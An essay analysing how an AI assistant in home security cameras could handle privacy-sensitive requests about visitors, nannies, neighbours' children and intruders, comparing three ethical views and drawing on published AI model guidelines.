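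Doormen know when everyone comes and goes, and residents trust them to be discreet. A doorman will tell a resident that a parcel has arrived, but a good one will not reveal when the teenager in another flat gets home each night. He may be discreet out of loyalty to another client, since the teenager's family also helps to pay him. But couriers don't pay him, and most people would still think it wrong for him to keep a notebook of one courier's movements for a curious resident. This suggests that he has direct duties to bystanders.

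Camera assistants differ from human agents mainly in memory and scale. A doorman forgets most visits within a week, while a camera assistant can search everything its maker stores. The same model may also make the same mistake in a million homes. The people a doorman watches can see him, and he may know whether a resident is a worried friend or a stalker, which the assistant usually cannot tell. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. A camera assistant needs a similar policy because it will give the worried friend and the stalker the same answer.

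### Six requests

The table shows how an assistant following each view would handle six requests if the camera and its face recognition are legal where the householder lives. If they are not, all three views rule out the illegal analysis.

| Request | Law-only view | No-wrongs view | Direct-duties view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is that?" | Name anyone the law allows | Name saved faces, but do not search for a stranger's identity | Name people who agreed to it, and describe others by what they are doing |
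| "Is he casing the house?" | Describe his actions and give a best guess | Describe his actions and say that his motive is unclear | Do the same, and mention likely innocent explanations |
| "Tell me whenever the neighbour's son comes home" | Set up the alert unless a law forbids it | Refuse | Refuse, and keep no record of his movements |
| "How long did the nanny sit down?" | Add up the minutes | Answer if she knows about such monitoring, and say what the camera missed | Say whether someone was looking after the baby, without timing her rests |
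| "Write a post warning the street about her" | Write it, avoiding defamation | Write only what the video supports, without implying guilt | Describe any crime, but leave out her face and identity |
| "Someone is forcing the back door" | Warn the householder and urge a call to emergency services | Do the same | Do the same |

"Who is that?" is easy to answer when Chris has agreed to let the householder save his face. All three views support answering "That looks like Chris", with some doubt expressed if the picture is poor. For a stranger holding a box, they all allow "Someone with a parcel", but they disagree about whether the assistant may then identify the stranger. A law-only assistant could compare the stranger's face with photographs online, where that is legal. The no-wrongs view would forbid this, because a tool that names any stranger would help a violent man find a woman who had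 moved to escape him. The direct-duties view would also stop the assistant from naming someone whose face the householder had saved without asking. This restriction would need an exception for a documented threat, as would a rule that people must agree before the householder saves their face.

A householder who asks "Is he casing the house?" wants to know a motive, which a clip seldom shows. A useful answer might be "He looked through the front window for five seconds and left. The video doesn't show why." If he also tried the door handle, the assistant should say that first under all three views. The law-only view has a fair point that a householder who asks for an opinion should get more than a refusal to speculate, and Askell and colleagues criticise deliberately vague answers as cowardly. The assistant could therefore add that people often look through a window to see whether anyone is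 home, but that trying several handles would be much more worrying. Askell and colleagues also count selective emphasis as deceptive, so the no-wrongs view may also require the innocent explanation if leaving it out would mislead the householder.

The request about the neighbour's son is easier to judge if we imagine 1,000 people making it. Suppose, for illustration, that 990 have harmless reasons, such as waiting for him to come and feed the cat, and the other ten are feuding with his family or have an unhealthy interest in him. Refusing is still better, because the 990 lose very little when they can message his parents instead, while agreeing would tell the other ten when a child is likely to be at home alone. Asking the householder for a reason would not help much, because the model could not check it. The assistant can still offer to alert the householder when somebody rings their doorbell.

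The three views differ most on the nanny's case. Her employer may be worried about the baby, and the nanny may have agreed to the camera. But the number of minutes could be badly wrong. A camera that records only when something moves may have no footage of a person sitting still, and a nanny in an armchair may be feeding the baby. An assistant that reported 90 minutes without mentioning these possibilities would mislead the employer and wrong the nanny. Answering a single question honestly seems acceptable if the nanny knows that the camera can measure such things. A daily total is harder to defend, because it turns a camera meant for the baby's safety into a way of timing the nanny's work. All three views would support telling the parents at once that the baby was alone in the bath.

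For the street warning, suppose that the woman rang the bell, waited and looked through a window. The assistant could not call her a thief under any of the views, because even the law-only view rules out defamation. But a post that said "Watch out for this woman" and then described her visit accurately would imply that she is dangerous without making a false statement. OpenAI gives the spread of damaging and inaccurate information through social media as an example of the harm a model's mistakes can do. Its rule against gratuitous negativity towards individuals would give her little protection, because a user can override it with an explicit instruction.

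If the woman did take a parcel, the assistant could write "Someone took a parcel from our porch at about two o'clock. Is anyone else missing one?" That warns the neighbours almost as well as her photograph would, and the householder can give the photograph to the police. The message is less effective if the thief is still going from door to door, and an accurate description of her coat and direction might then help. If "her" means the nanny, the neighbours usually have no need to know, and the post could stop her from getting future jobs. The householder should give any evidence that she hurt a child to the police.

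The views agree that when someone is forcing the back door, the assistant should say which door it is, how many people it can see and whether they have got in. It should also urge the householder to call emergency services and stay away from the door. The intruder's interest in privacy is no reason to withhold any of this. The assistant should still be accurate, because reporting a weapon it hasn't seen could lead the householder or the police to use more force than they need.

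OpenAI says a model should speak up without being asked if a user's live video shows a danger that could soon injure or kill the user. In its example, the model says nothing when someone leaves a pan on the stove, but warns them when dark smoke appears. By the same test, a home camera's assistant should probably say nothing about a person standing near the back door, but warn the user about a crowbar in the door frame.

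The no-wrongs view gives the most reasonable answers to single requests, and it leaves the householder in charge. The direct-duties view is more convincing when the assistant itself chooses the words or joins up the records, because one unfair adjective or one more entry is seldom a wrong by itself. Askell and colleagues support part of this, since they generally hold Claude to a higher standard for things nobody told it to do. That often includes using a word like "lingering". The maker asked for a description and the householder may have asked for nothing, so the model chose the suspicious word on its own.

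### Duties an assistant could follow

An assistant should report what it saw before saying what that might mean. If it says "A man tried the handle and walked away" rather than "Attempted burglary", the householder can judge the event for themselves. Every description involves some interpretation, and even "tried the handle" implies a purpose, but "his hand was on the handle" is much easier to check against the clip than "he was planning a burglary". In an emergency, the assistant should not delay the warning to do this. "Someone is breaking the back window" describes what it saw and makes the danger obvious.

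The assistant should also state uncertainty, but only where it could change what the householder does. People may stop reading warnings that appear on every message, and if every claim is marked "possibly", the householder can't tell which ones are more doubtful. Askell and colleagues list excessive caveats among the ways a model can be unhelpful. "He is holding something, possibly a tool" is worth the extra word, but "possibly a cat" rarely is. The stated doubt should also be calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a maker uses "probably" for claims that are 80% likely, about 80 of every 100 such claims should turn out to be true.

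An assistant at a front door almost never needs to infer sensitive traits, such as a visitor's religion, health, sexuality or immigration status. Appearance is a harder case. After a burglary, the police may ask about the burglar's sex, approximate age and skin colour, and the assistant should be able to describe them. It can do so without including these features in every alert or using them to guess anything else about the person. Health is also difficult, because a camera that detects an elderly resident's fall may save their life. The resident can agree to that monitoring in advance, whereas a visitor with a limp has not agreed to any. The assistant should still report a visitor who collapses.

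A rule against building movement histories of people who do not use the system would protect the dog walker better than a rule about single clips. The householder could try to get round it by asking about one day at a time. Askell and colleagues recognise a similar problem when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and setting a policy for all such requests, rather than judging each one alone, helps here too. The assistant could answer a question about today's walk but decline to compile a record of the last 40. The best objection is that a stalking victim may need such a record to get a court order. An exception could cover the reported person's repeated visits to the victim's door, but not the times that person only walked past. Another could cover a carer who has agreed to have the camera check her hours.

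Children need extra care because they cannot agree to the analysis and may be at particular risk if someone learns their routine. Parents are responsible for their children and need to know where they are, so the assistant has good reason to tell a parent that a toddler has opened the gate. But a parent's authority does not extend to the neighbour's son or a daughter's friends. If the model mistakes a small adult for a child, the householder may not get a name or a history entry, which is usually a smaller harm than giving a stranger a child's schedule. The assistant should report immediate danger whatever age the person appears to be.

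Except in an emergency, only a person should call the police. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user is worried about someone who is hanging around outside late at night and will not leave. OpenAI wants the model to advise calling emergency services, but it labels a reply in which the model contacts the police itself as "Overstepping". The number of home cameras is another reason for caution. If ten million cameras each mistook something for a break-in once every five years, and their assistants called the police automatically, they would make two million false calls a year, or nearly 5,500 a day.

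The best argument for letting an assistant call for help is that the householder may be asleep, injured or on a plane when a real break-in starts. OpenAI has compared a model that takes actions to a consultant who may do only what the client has agreed to, and it wants such models to avoid irreversible steps where possible. On that principle, a householder could authorise the assistant in advance to contact a staffed monitoring centre if they do not respond within, say, 30 seconds, and someone there could watch the clip and call the police. If no one is available to do this and the video clearly shows a life in danger, it is better for the assistant to call automatically than not to call.

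### Paternalism, disloyalty and missed threats

Paternalism usually means restricting people for their own good. A householder could fairly accuse an assistant of it for hiding an alarming clip to spare their nerves, but not really for refusing to track the neighbour's son, since that refusal protects the boy. An assistant can still be irritating without being paternalistic, and Askell and colleagues warn against lecturing users, assuming bad intent, and refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. When a doorbell assistant refuses a request, it should therefore do so in one sentence and offer whatever help it still can. For example, it might say "I can't track your neighbours, but I can tell you when someone rings your bell."

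Disloyalty is a more serious charge, because the householder pays for the service and the courier does not. Much of what the courier needs also helps the householder, who gains nothing from a false claim about a gun. But their interests do conflict when the householder wants to time the nanny's breaks or track the neighbour's movements. A maker should admit this, and can at least explain the assistant's limits before anyone buys the camera. Askell and colleagues want Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines a task, instead of quietly doing it badly. An assistant could likewise refuse openly to time the nanny's breaks without the disloyalty of pretending to have no record of her.

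Competition may work against this kind of honesty. OpenAI gives the companies that build on its models broad freedom, partly because it expects customers to abandon products that restrict them too much. The risk of losing customers protects householders, who can choose another camera, but not couriers, who can't choose the doorbells on their route. A maker that refuses to compile couriers' movements may lose sales to one that agrees. Rules that applied to all makers would remove that disadvantage.

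The charge that a restrained assistant will miss a real threat is partly right. Most of the candidate duties limit its judgments about people but still let it report what they do. "Someone has tried three car doors" gives a householder more warning than "suspicious man", and more to tell the police. But sometimes the danger is clear only from a pattern. If the same person stops outside the house for a minute on five consecutive nights, each visit looks harmless, and an assistant that keeps no history of strangers will not connect them.

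Allowing longer searches after a reported crime would reduce this risk, but the assistant would still miss someone who has only stopped outside. To find such people automatically, it would have to compare everyone who passed, including the neighbour who stops there every night while walking the dog.
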